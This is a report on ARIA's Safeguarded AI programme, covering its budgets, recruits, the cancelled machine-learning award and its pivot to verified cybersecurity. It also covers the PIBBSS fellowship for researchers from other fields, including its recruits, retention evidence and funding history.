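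A separate problem is that proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes a lot of highly specialised work. The agenda depends on AI greatly reducing this work, but not on any particular method for doing so.

### How ARIA divided the money

Dalrymple designed the programme around what he expected sceptics to say. Each of its three technical areas was supposed to prove one claim wrong:

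- The first area, mathematical tools, was a response to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- Machine learning was to show that AI systems with guarantees could compete with ordinary ones.
- The applications area had to find an organisation that would actually use such a system.

He hoped this would change the behaviour of AI developers as well as researchers. In his simplified game-theoretic model, developers have reason to agree on the safe route if they believe it will take less than 15 years and bring in over 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

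The table gives the budgets for the first two areas. Some figures come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice from a network that publicises research funding. They are the amounts ARIA offered or planned, and it may have spent less.

| Part of the programme | Call | Budget | Teams planned | Recruits sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools: theory | April 2024 | up to £3.5m for the first year, then about £1.9m | 10–16 | mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists |
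| Tools: social and legal questions | October 2024 | £3.4m | 2–6 | lawyers, economists, social and political scientists |
| Tools: software and user interfaces | February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | software developers and interface designers |
| Machine learning: planning | April 2025 | £1m | up to 5 | founders of a new non-profit |
| Machine learning: research | June 2025 | £18m | 1 | a non-profit based in the UK |

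These sums come to £42m, leaving about £17m for applications and everything else. Theory came first because most of the programme depended on it, but it accounted for only about 9% of the total.

The £18m award had the strictest conditions. ARIA wanted the tools to be public, but it expected that the machine-learning work could be misused, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for a harmful one. It therefore asked for excellent cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity. For-profit companies and universities could not hold the award directly, though they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6m from other sources and explain how they would become independent of ARIA. A new organisation that raised only the minimum would still have depended on ARIA for 83% of its initial funding.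 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in late 2025.

For applications, Dalrymple planned to pay a larger group of part-time teams to find out what customers needed, and later to support two to four full teams. He had meant to leave applications until last, but moved them forward after people told him to learn earlier whether anyone could use the tools. HASH, a start-up, was one of the early recruits. According to ARIA, its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

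### Recruiting people from outside AI safety

ARIA gives £3.5m as the upper limit for theory funding in the first year, and it lists 22 theory projects, well above the 10 to 16 it had expected. Some online summaries say that all 22 came from the first call. If they did, and ARIA kept to the limit, it spread its theory money thinly. The average project would have received at most about £160,000, which would probably pay for one or two junior researchers for a year.

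Many of the recruits are category theorists. Category theory is a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. It was useful here because ARIA wanted a common language for very different models. For example, models of an epidemic and a power grid use different mathematics, but a lockdown changes electricity demand, so a planner may need to combine them. Other recruits study programming languages, logic or the verification of systems that involve chance. Two are independent researchers, one project belongs to a small company, and three are at universities in Estonia and Italy.

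The titles suggest that ARIA reached well beyond AI safety. Fourteen of the 22, including *Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics* and *Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets*, do not mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. Exceptions include Vanessa Kosoy, who received a grant for the learning-theoretic agenda, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who co-wrote the paper that defined guaranteed safe AI.

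ARIA made joining easy by describing the work in the recruits' own terms. Before the programme began, Dalrymple wrote questions about string diagrams and Petri nets (two ways of drawing systems) and about combining different kinds of uncertainty, and a workshop in December 2023 added more. In its call, ARIA listed these subjects as welcome and told applicants they did not need to know every concept it mentioned. A category theorist could therefore apply without first learning machine learning, which avoided much of the retraining that Kitcher saw as an obstacle to changing fields.

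However, mathematicians may accept the funding and continue their existing research. ARIA seems to have foreseen this, because it asked applicants to explain how the project differed from what they would have done without its support. They also had to state the problem formally and compare two or three ways of solving it. These are sensible questions, but a good applicant can describe almost any project as new. What the recruits work on after the grant would be better evidence of whether it changed their research.

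The process was also quick. Applicants had 47 days to write a single proposal, and ARIA planned to tell them the result 90 days after the call opened. It was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time and to let early-career researchers lead projects, which is unusual for university grants. It also invited people who make mathematical videos and tutorials, so that more engineers could learn to use the results.

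For the social and legal questions, ARIA chose six teams, including the Institute for Law & AI, the AI & Democracy Foundation and a group at the University of Warwick that studies how to combine people's preferences. Several of these organisations already specialised in AI, so this part of the programme probably brought in fewer newcomers than the theory call did.

### What held the researchers together

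ARIA expected the theory teams to meet every quarter and spend substantial time making their work compatible. It also planned to choose one researcher as lead author of a shared, dissertation-length definition of the modelling language, which the software teams were to receive in September 2026. A joint product with a deadline gives people a stronger reason to talk than a conference does, but it can also push them to agree on one approach too early.

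ARIA judged the projects partly on collaboration. Twice a year it planned to survey all the researchers confidentially about how well the others collaborated. It also planned to look at whether teams were using each other's results and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about them. ARIA called these rough measures of a researcher's Shapley value, a game theory concept that divides credit for a joint result by averaging what each person adds to the group over every order in which its members could have joined. ARIA also counted the start of a research community beyond the programme as part of the result. All this was far more demanding than the yearly blog post that Sloan required. But colleagues who rate each other have reasons to be generous, and someone working alone on a difficult problem may score badly.

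All the theory had to be open. Researchers had to publish text and software under permissive licences, and could hold patents only if they promised not to use them aggressively. This should help the subfield outlast the programme, because other people can build on the results without permission from ARIA or the original teams.

The grants were short, running until September 2025. Researchers who wanted another year had to submit a new proposal and compete with new applicants for a little over half as much money. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's, as closed. A closed project may just have finished, and the list does not show whether its researchers still work on guaranteed safe AI. A mathematician with a permanent university post can use a one-year grant to try a new subject at little risk, but can just as easily go back to the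 old one afterwards.

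## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: the cancelled parts and the new aims

Safeguarded AI was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through gatekeepers. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, ARIA gave up most of that plan. It kept the mathematics and the software tools, but its first use for them is now computer security.

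### The cancelled £18 million award

ARIA intended the programme's largest single award for a non-profit that would do all of the programme's machine-learning research. The work would run from early 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025), a notice to possible founders. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids, and full proposals were due on 1 October 2025.

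ARIA ended the competition shortly before applications closed, so nobody won the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, matched his impression. He now thought that commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, and he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed. Unless ARIA had moved the October deadline, it made this decision about two months before the interview appeared.

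Dalrymple's reasoning looks sound for software. In a later call for proposals, ARIA cites a test of ordinary language models on 12,504 formal specifications. The models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% of those in Lean, which mathematicians also use. The test did not cover controllers for physical systems, though the £18m was also meant to pay for training controllers that people could check against a mathematical model of such a system.

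By cancelling the award, ARIA also gave up the part of the programme most clearly designed to outlast it, since the non-profit was meant to become independent.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

Early in 2026 ARIA dropped the second round of applications, in which a few full teams were to build AI systems for physical settings such as energy networks. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to customers than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers would not openly release the most dangerous AI, because a gatekeeper gives no protection against a model that anyone can download and run without one. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved this assumption.

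Dalrymple stepped down as director that spring and became a technical adviser. He had served almost three years, and directors usually serve three, with a possible two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). The article argues that a fixed term makes directors quicker to cut weak projects and put more into promising ones. His successor, Nora Ammann, had helped run the programme since before it began.

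Dalrymple had also become much less worried about AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to the notes for *Alignment with Awakening*, a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he has given up hope that the world will agree to make everyone use AI safely, mainly because of China's drive to make its own advanced chips. He now hopes that well-behaved AI systems will use formal proofs to show one another that they can be trusted, and work together against dangerous ones. His optimism may have made the change easier, but ARIA's stated reasons do not depend on it.

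Ammann's May 2026 thesis made the new direction official. ARIA moved the £18m to the tools and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme's main aim became "societal resilience", which here means building software and infrastructure that can withstand attacks and failures. ARIA also reused the cancelled area's label, Technical Area 2, for applications, so the label means different things in documents from before and after the change.

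| Part of the programme | Earlier plan | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | A common language for models, specifications and proofs | Contracts and objectives unchanged |
| Software tools | A public toolkit for writing and checking models | Continues, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | One non-profit with £18m | Cancelled |
| Physical applications | A first round of small projects, then a few full teams | First round continues to its end; second round dropped |
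| Cybersecurity | No separate call | £20m call |
| Use of frontier AI | International agreement to deploy it through gatekeepers | No longer the main aim |

The budget is hard to reconcile with these changes. In earlier calls, ARIA offered up to £23m for theory, tools and social research. Adding the £18m, the £20m for cybersecurity and the £1m for planning bids gives £62m, without counting the first round of applications, but the programme's budget is still £59m. ARIA must have spent, or be planning to spend, less than the maximum on at least one of these.

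### Tools for AI agents

ARIA now expects AI agents to be the main users of the toolkit. Under the ARIA thesis, many agents would work in parallel, each on its own copy of a shared database of models, specifications and proofs. The database could reject any new theorem without a proof that passed the checker. If two agents made conflicting changes, it would identify the rule that the combination broke. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a proof checker can't determine whether these describe the right problem.

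One part of this is Kolm, an early-stage proof database designed to work with Lean. According to the notes from The Cognitive Revolution, the work is on track to produce usable tools by the end of 2027.

### HACMS, the precedent

ARIA cites High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that verified software can resist attackers. Researchers used formal methods to harden the control systems of real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. A red team then tested the systems by trying to break into them. According to ARIA, the verified components withstood the attacks.

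One of them was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. If it keeps programs separated, an attacker who takes over one of them cannot use it to control the rest. The proof was extremely laborious, though. ARIA estimates that it took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

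ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work, because finding a proof means searching a huge number of possibilities, which AI does increasingly well.

HACMS is good evidence that the method works, but a less encouraging precedent for its wider adoption. About a decade later, ARIA still describes formal methods as historically too slow and expensive for wide use. An impressive demonstration evidently did not solve that problem, so the new programme's effect will probably depend more on how much AI cuts the cost than on how impressive its own demonstrations are. HACMS also offers no precedent for the programme's original hope of changing how companies deploy frontier AI.

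Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, the programme ARIA uses as its example, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. But the interest in cybersecurity began before she took over. In the November interview, Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that they once sent over dedicated wires.

### The £20 million cybersecurity call

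In May 2026 ARIA invited applications from "blue teams", which would build and verify security software, and from one red team to attack it. It planned to give three to six blue teams about £2.5–3.5m each, and the red team £2–3m. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team would spend six weeks building and proving, give the red team a week to attack, and spend the last week studying the results and choosing its next target.

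One suggested target is a server for SSH, the system that administrators use to control computers remotely. The attacker has no login and can send any data to the server. The team would have to prove that none of it makes the server misbehave or let the attacker in.

ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software. An attacker needs to find some behaviour that the designers did not intend, and if a proof rules out all such behaviour, there is nothing to find. The argument covers only attacks on the code itself, not phishing, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers. ARIA cites an estimate that attacks on code account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

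This call is also for different recruits. ARIA wants people who have delivered serious software and understand both security and formal proof, and it excludes projects that only build tools. A blue team would usually have two to four people and could spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle, more than the average theory project could have received in its first year.

Applications closed on 1 July. ARIA had planned to notify the applicants by 31 July and start work on 1 September, but in autumn 2026 it was still promising to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". It may already have chosen them. Innovate UK Business Connect lists another round for blue teams, with a cut-off on 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. ARIA is not seeking a red team in this round, which suggests that it has found one.

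### Does the community still serve the original agenda?

It arguably does. The theorists are still working on world models, specifications and certificates, including for systems whose probabilities nobody knows. The paper that defined guaranteed safe AI included verified code translation as an example, so proofs about software were always part of the agenda. In the podcast interview, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use safely inside a properly engineered container. The AI works inside the container, and people take out only the software or small neural networks that the AI has proved to meet the specification. On this view, a verified SSH server is an early product of the same method.

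However, the original programme aimed to limit what powerful AI could do, and a verified server does not limit the AI that wrote it. Anyone with access to the same model can still use it to do harm elsewhere. ARIA judges blue teams on the proof, the software's value for security and the chance that someone will use it. A team could do well on all three without having any view about advanced AI. ARIA has also moved the programme from a funding area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

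ARIA once hoped to persuade AI companies to accept gatekeepers, but in the November interview Dalrymple presented the toolkit as a source of difficult tasks on which they could train their next models. A proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases, so training on these tasks could make models better at writing correct code. It would also make them more capable, without committing the companies to deploy them differently.

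The methods are therefore largely the same, but the central question has changed from how to confine powerful AI to how much software and machinery AI can help to verify. Formal verification with AI is now a related agenda rather than the same one, at least in the part of the programme that recruits new teams. The theory work is closer to the original agenda and could still serve it if governments become interested in gatekeepers again. Anyone measuring the programme's retention should count the verification and theory groups separately.

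The new agenda may be easier to sustain because banks and power companies already need secure software, whereas no one was obliged to buy a gatekeeper. But work that has paying customers depends less on a programme for neglected research, and might have grown without ARIA.

### What the change cost the researchers

The teams preparing bids for the machine-learning award probably lost the most. ARIA paid for their planning, but anyone who had lined up co-founders or donors for the new non-profit had to let them down. ARIA did at least stop before the deadline, so the remaining applicants didn't have to finish proposals it expected to reject.

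Teams in the first round of physical applications lost the next stage they had been working towards. ARIA let them finish and said it was considering extensions for a small number that had made exceptional progress. HASH, the start-up working on pharmaceutical supply chains, had found industrial partners to continue with.

The theorists' contracts did not change, so the harm to them is less obvious. ARIA recruited many of them to describe systems that mix physical processes, chance and unknown probabilities. Much security software is simpler in this respect. For example, a program that decides which devices may join a network has a definite set of states and rules. ARIA intends to move on to richer systems as the tools improve, but the programme may end before anyone needs the theorists' most original work.

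All the public accounts of the cancellation seem to come from ARIA and Dalrymple. The apparent silence of the applicants and funded teams is only weak evidence that they were content, since many of them may want to apply to ARIA again.

ARIA may still have been right to change its plan. Spending £18m on abilities that were about to become widely available would have been wasteful, and researchers who joined an ARIA programme knew that its director could redirect it. But the next founder ARIA asks to build an organisation around an unpopular agenda has good reason to ask what happens if the director changes course.

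### After November 2027

The blue teams' projects must finish by the end of November 2027, and the whole programme ends that year. A team accepted on 30 November 2026 would have less than a year of funding once it had signed a contract. The community also knows in advance when its money for theory, tools and applications will run out, which will happen at almost the same time for all three. The BioBE Center's last Sloan grant, by contrast, was partly for finding other income.

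ARIA lists the toolkit's future as an open question. Someone will have to maintain the software, write documentation, agree on standards and bring in contributors, but ARIA does not name an organisation or a budget for this in the thesis. The open licences allow anyone to take over the work but provide no funding for it. ARIA is also undecided about another call for applications in 2027.

ARIA has thought more about the security products. Blue teams keep ownership of the systems they build but must publish their specifications and proofs. ARIA offers to introduce the teams to customers, investors and other funders. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the system openly.

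Some related work already has other funding, though not all of it is independent of ARIA. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme pays for open-source tools that help AI agents negotiate securely and verify what they have agreed. It could employ some of the same people, but they would still depend on ARIA. AI companies also fund research on automated proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has built a model for proving theorems in Lean. Such models could make ARIA's toolkit far more useful, but their developers have no obligation to maintain the toolkit and could build their own.

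## PIBBSS, now Principles of Intelligence: a fellowship for scientists from other fields

Nora Ammann spent three years bringing researchers from other fields into AI safety before she joined ARIA in 2024. In 2021 she and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems). Its main programme is a three-month fellowship for researchers who study intelligence in brains, animals, societies or physical systems. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

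PIBBSS lets its fellows work on many agendas, whereas ARIA paid its mathematicians to work towards one design. PIBBSS fellows have chosen subjects as far apart as liability law and army ants. It makes more sense to judge the programme by whether its recruits stay in AI safety, and whether any of them start an agenda that other people join, because results in any single subfield can't show whether PIBBSS has worked.

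### The bet

In *PIBBSS* (2022), Ammann wrote that the fellowship aimed to bring knowledge into AI alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. Lucas Teixeira, who became the organisation's head of research, explained the reasoning in the discussion under Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Safety researchers can't yet experiment on the very advanced AI that worries them, so they have to study stand-ins. Today's language models may be the closest, but Teixeira thinks people make mistakes when they forget that these models are only stand-ins.

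Brains, ant colonies and legal systems are stand-ins too, and scientists have studied them for much longer. Neuroscientists can describe the activity of thousands of cells at once, and lawyers know how to make companies pay for risks they impose on others. Matthew Lutz, a fellow in 2023, had studied army ants, whose colonies do things that no single ant could. He ran experiments to test whether groups of language models gain abilities that one stronger model lacks.

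Such comparisons can mislead, because an artificial network may share few of the properties that make a method work on brains. In their retrospective on the 2023 fellowship, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2024) quote a fellow who learned that the methods of computational neuroscience do not transfer directly to AI models, and that some may be no use for understanding them. Finding this out is a reasonable use of three months, provided fellows report failures as readily as successes.

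### How the fellowship works

Applicants send a CV and a statement of why they want to take part. Board members, alumni and former mentors read these, and the better applicants go on to write research proposals and attend interviews. PIBBSS then matches them with mentors, who make the final decision. As the fellowship became better known, the organisers raised the standard for passing the first stage, so about the same number of people passed it each year.

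In the latest round, described in *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026), applicants develop a project during the interviews and don't need to arrive with one. This suits someone who knows a lot about evolution but doesn't know which AI safety question it could help answer. ARIA's theory applicants, by contrast, had to submit a full proposal at the start.

Fellows first join a reading group on AI risk. In 2023 they met at a retreat of four or five days, worked remotely for about six weeks and spent another six weeks in a shared office in Prague. Most had a mentor from AI alignment, but a few worked alone. Ammann and Nešić thought this went well and eased the shortage of mentors. Each fellow wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end, setting out the goal, the plan, how the work might reduce AI risk and how it might fail. After a second retreat they presented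 their projects at a symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. Two people ran the programme, filling the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts between them, with some outside help.

| Cohort | Fellows | Format and changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | 20 | Two retreats and an optional office in Prague |
| Summer 2023 | 18 | Six weeks together in Prague; reports and symposium added |
| Summer 2024 | 12 | Three months together in London; programme director hired, closing retreat cut |
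| Summer 2025 | reportedly 17 | Track on cooperative AI added |
| Winter 2026–27 | about 20 planned | Cape Town; closing retreat restored |

The fellowship also had a summer cohort in London in 2026, and PIBBSS ran a separate fellowship with Iliad that summer, according to *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*. By mid-2026 PIBBSS counted over 73 alumni, which roughly matches the table if the total includes some of its longer-term researchers.

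The reports and the symposium were a response to the first year, 2022, when the organisers were fairly happy with the research but little of it appeared in a form that others could read by the end of the summer. They suspected that academic careers were partly to blame, because fellows aimed for journal papers, which take much longer than forum posts. Inexperienced fellows also struggled, so PIBBSS looked for more senior people. Fellows in 2023 had on average about three more years of research experience than those in 2022, and the 2024 cohort was more senior still.

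PIBBSS had less success covering the "social systems" in its name. In 2022 it attracted plenty of philosophers, physicists and brain scientists but too few people from law, politics and institutional economics. Most of the 2023 projects again drew on natural systems.

### Four recruits

Adam Shai is the best example of a newcomer who started something. He had a doctorate from Caltech and had spent over a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. He joined PIBBSS as an affiliate, a position introduced in January 2024 that lasts longer than the fellowship and is for people who can already do independent research.

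Shai works on computational mechanics, a theory from the physics of complex systems about what information a perfect predictor must store. Suppose a hidden machine switches between three states and prints letters whose frequencies depend on its state. An observer who sees only the letters can at best assign a probability to each state, such as 70%, 20% and 10%, and revise these after each letter. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the theory predicts the pattern these points will form. Shai and his collaborators trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next letter, and found the predicted pattern in the network's internal activity.

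They had used a theory from another field to work out what to look for inside a neural network, which is what PIBBSS hoped would happen. In a funding request on the donation website Manifund, PIBBSS called Shai's write-up the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Upvotes show that a post attracted interest, which an unpopular agenda lacks, though they are weaker evidence that it is correct. Shai later founded Simplex, an organisation for this research, and arranged to mentor newcomers at MATS, a much larger AI safety fellowship.

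PIBBSS probably sped up the agenda and found it an audience, rather than creating it. Ammann acknowledged that the ideas were already relatively mature when Shai arrived. Teixeira, who had worked as a research engineer, helped with the experiments, and PIBBSS believes he made them considerably better and faster. PIBBSS also held a hackathon on computational mechanics in June 2024.

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law at Touro University, was a fellow in 2023. He asked how tort law, which lets people sue for harm, could make AI companies more careful. Part of his answer is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability is not enough for a disaster whose damages no company or insurer could pay.

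Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the company could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $10 million. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If such an accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the court would have to award about $9.9 billion to make the company's expected payment equal the expected harm. That is nearly all the company could pay, so the remedy works only if the smaller accident happens early and the company is rich.

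Vox covered Weil's paper, and he later joined the PIBBSS board. He did not have to give up his university post to work on AI, so his research can continue without PIBBSS. The same is true of Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 papers on complex systems. Rosas had looked at AI before and seen mainly engineers building bigger models and vague talk about policy. He changed his mind at a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 and became an affiliate. A few days of good conversation may be enough to recruit a senior scientist, though Rosas must already have been curious enough to attend.

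Agustín Martínez Suñé, a 2024 fellow, combined automated planning with language models to obtain measurable safety guarantees for AI agents. This work is close to guaranteed safe AI, so PIBBSS brought a researcher into an agenda that ARIA was funding on a far larger scale. The organisers report that the fellowship led directly to a postdoctoral job offer, and that he began to set up an AI safety scholarship in Argentina.

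PIBBSS picked most of these people as examples of its success, and they are not typical of its fellows.

### How many stay?

The organisers have published more impressions of the fellowship's results than counts. Of the 20 fellows in 2022, they believed that 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk, and that 12 did so largely because of the fellowship. They also thought that six to ten had made interesting progress in their research, but said it was too early to tell who would stay. In 2023 Ammann and Nešić were "positively surprised" by how many fellows kept working on AI risk. They gave no percentage, but said that some had joined other safety organisations or programmes and others were teaching university courses on the subject.

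Mentors also gave good reviews. In 2024, eight of the nine who answered were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. But they had just spent a summer helping a fellow, so they were not neutral judges of whether it was worthwhile.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is more independent. Clay collected 647 profiles of past participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety, which several readers found surprisingly high. He had no formal definition of AI safety work, and he used AI tools to extract some of the data and judged the rest by eye. He asked readers to treat the result as a rough indication.

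Only 31 of the profiles are from PIBBSS, and Clay does not give a separate retention figure for them. He found people through LinkedIn, where a fellow who has returned to their original field has little reason to mention an AI safety fellowship. PIBBSS had taken at least 50 fellows, so at least 19 are missing. If 25 of the 31 had stayed, which is about the average rate across all nine programmes, the true rate for 50 fellows could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the missing 19 stayed, to 88%, if all of them did.

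Five of the 31 PIBBSS fellows (16%) had already done another AI safety fellowship, compared with 12% across the nine programmes. On these numbers, PIBBSS does not recruit an unusually high share of people new to the field, but a difference of one or two people would change the result.

Neither source has a comparison group. Some fellows would have moved into AI safety anyway, and Clay lists this as the question he does not know how to answer. PIBBSS could start by following up with applicants who were interviewed but did not get a place. They would resemble the fellows in ability and interest, though mentors presumably turned some of them down for good reasons.

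Clay's figure also covers anyone still in AI safety, so it can't show how many fellows stayed with the agenda they worked on at PIBBSS.

### Kidd's argument, and his worry about drift

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 as a regrantor on Manifund, which let him decide where to give other donors' money. His reasoning resembles Kitcher's. If he had to choose one portfolio for the whole field, he would choose that of MATS, where about half the research is applied, but AI companies and MATS already fund that kind of work. PIBBSS supports basic research that will often come to nothing but might be critical if the usual methods fail, for example because AI abilities suddenly jump.

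Kidd also thought PIBBSS could train what MATS calls "connectors", people who link theory with experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. Few employers look for them, and they take years to develop. He thought a programme for them should ideally last 12 to 24 months, and that the ten weeks of MATS were far too short. But the PIBBSS fellowship is only a few weeks longer, so this is an argument for its affiliate positions rather than the fellowship.

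A commenter doubted that such research would have time to produce useful results, arguing that easier methods would succeed first if AI advances slowly, and that nothing is likely to help if it advances very fast. Kidd answered that theory might still be useful if progress stalls for some years, or if people need to check safety research done by AI. The commenter found the second possibility more persuasive.

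Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS was turning from "weird ideas" towards mainstream interpretability, which studies what happens inside existing models. He thought this might attract more funding but would be a mistake, because few other organisations supported strange ideas. He also wanted PIBBSS to publish how it chose applicants and research topics. He admitted that he could not evaluate such speculative research himself and would rather rely on experts, whom PIBBSS seemed well placed to provide. This weakens the case for funding unpopular agendas in general, because the people best able to judge the work are often the ones asking for the money.

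Ammann agreed that PIBBSS had changed, but gave a different reason. After two years she was not entirely happy with its research. She had seen many attractive theories lead nowhere because nothing forced the people proposing them to make predictions about a real system. She wanted projects that began with theory and then tested it, and thought 10–15% of a cohort should do empirical machine learning. Above 20%, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing its character.

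Teixeira described the changes as updates to the founding idea. He preferred quick experiments on current models, and the first group of affiliates strongly reflected that preference, but he did not think the fellowship should be limited to his taste. Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, who could hardly have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from present-day systems. Teixeira said yes, and doubted that Carnot or Shannon had worked without drawing on the practical engineering of their day. A former mentor who works on interpretability added that PIBBSS was very unlikely to focus only on that field.

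The 2024 project list partly supports Kidd. About half of the 12 projects worked directly on language models, and the organisers noted more work on present-day systems than in 2023. They planned to restore the balance of research directions in 2025, calling diversity the programme's usual strength. But few of these projects were mainstream. One studied whether language models develop cooperation as human cultures do, and another studied how to look for consciousness in them. Matthew Clarke's project was the clearest case of ordinary interpretability. Clarke, who had moved from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into separate features, and found that the features often occur together rather than independently.

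Funding does not seem to have been the only cause. Ammann dated the change in her thinking to the summer of 2023, and Kidd himself said that large funders were moving away from both interpretability and agent foundations by 2024. An organisation that chose its work only to attract funding would have chosen something else, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The change may still have made PIBBSS easier to fund, since a donor can understand an experiment on a language model more easily than a new theory of agency.

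Ammann stopped running PIBBSS in June 2024, in the middle of these changes, and joined Safeguarded AI, first as a technical specialist and later as programme director. She stayed on as president of the PIBBSS board. Her move was a success for AI safety as a whole, because she had learned to recruit across disciplines on a small budget and went on to help spend a very large one. PIBBSS coped without its founder in charge, with Teixeira taking over research and Nešić operations, but a programme with so few staff can easily lose much of its experience when one person leaves for a better-funded job.

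### A programme on short grants

| Date | Source | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $186,000 |
| 2024 | Kidd, through Manifund | $25,000 |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy, in three grants | $1,686,290 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,014,000, mostly conditional |

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its first grant for a summer fellowship, so it is reasonable to divide the grant among the 18 fellows in the 2023 cohort, which gives about $13,300 each. The full cost was probably higher, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money that year. If PIBBSS had spent both grants entirely on the fellowship, it would have spent about $23,600 per fellow. PIBBSS later told donors that an additional fellow cost roughly $30,000 for three months and an affiliate $50,000 for six. The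 2025 grants, listed in Good Ventures' *PIBBSS* (2025), may cover more than one cohort, so dividing them by one year's fellows would be misleading.

Between the two Open Philanthropy awards, PIBBSS was short of money. In 2024 it cut the closing retreat to save money, and the organisers later said they had underestimated how much a proper ending mattered. Participants that year also wanted a more cohesive cohort and more support after the fellowship. When the 2024 programme ended, PIBBSS could only invite expressions of interest for 2025 and promise to open applications once funding was confirmed. It opened them fairly soon, judging by the dates in AI Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS*, but such a delay is awkward for the academics it most wants, because a professor who needs to arrange a summer's leave may accept another offer while waiting.

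PIBBSS estimated that another month of operation would cost about $20,000, so Kidd's grant covered about five weeks. Its request to donors set out three budgets. The smallest, $1.2 million, would pay for a year with ten fellows and four technical staff. Its preferred budget, $3 million, would pay for 18 months with 20 fellows and seven technical staff. Gavin Leech, a donor who had volunteered on its admissions team, commented on the same page that PIBBSS usually had less than a year of funding left, although its strategy depended on a few big successes that might take many years. Such a strategy needs steady funding even though most annual reviews will cover years without a big success.

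One response was to look for donors who wanted to fund particular subjects. A cooperative AI fund had helped fund the 2024 fellowship. The organisers planned to seek more targeted funding for 2025, when they announced the cooperative AI track. Targeted funding brings in money that would not have gone to a general fellowship, but it lets donors choose some of the topics.

Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 award to PIBBSS depended on PIBBSS raising money elsewhere. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,014,000, of which all but $20,000 is a matching pledge. Under the rules in its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, PIBBSS had to raise money from outside donors by a deadline no later than September 2026, and the funder would match it at an agreed rate. To collect the whole pledge, PIBBSS would need to raise $994,000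 if the funder added one dollar for each dollar raised, or about $249,000 if it added four. The pledge is not legally binding. Money from Jaan Tallinn, the funder behind the pledge, does not count towards the match, and neither does money received before the announcement, so PIBBSS could not use Open Philanthropy funds already in its account.

The fund's method also gives extra weight to applicants who accept a match, so PIBBSS would probably have received a smaller recommendation for an ordinary grant. The evaluators seem to have disagreed about it. The three on one track recommended $1,002,000, while the six on the main track recommended only $12,000, though some may have recommended less because they knew others were supporting PIBBSS. With different evaluators, PIBBSS might have received almost nothing.

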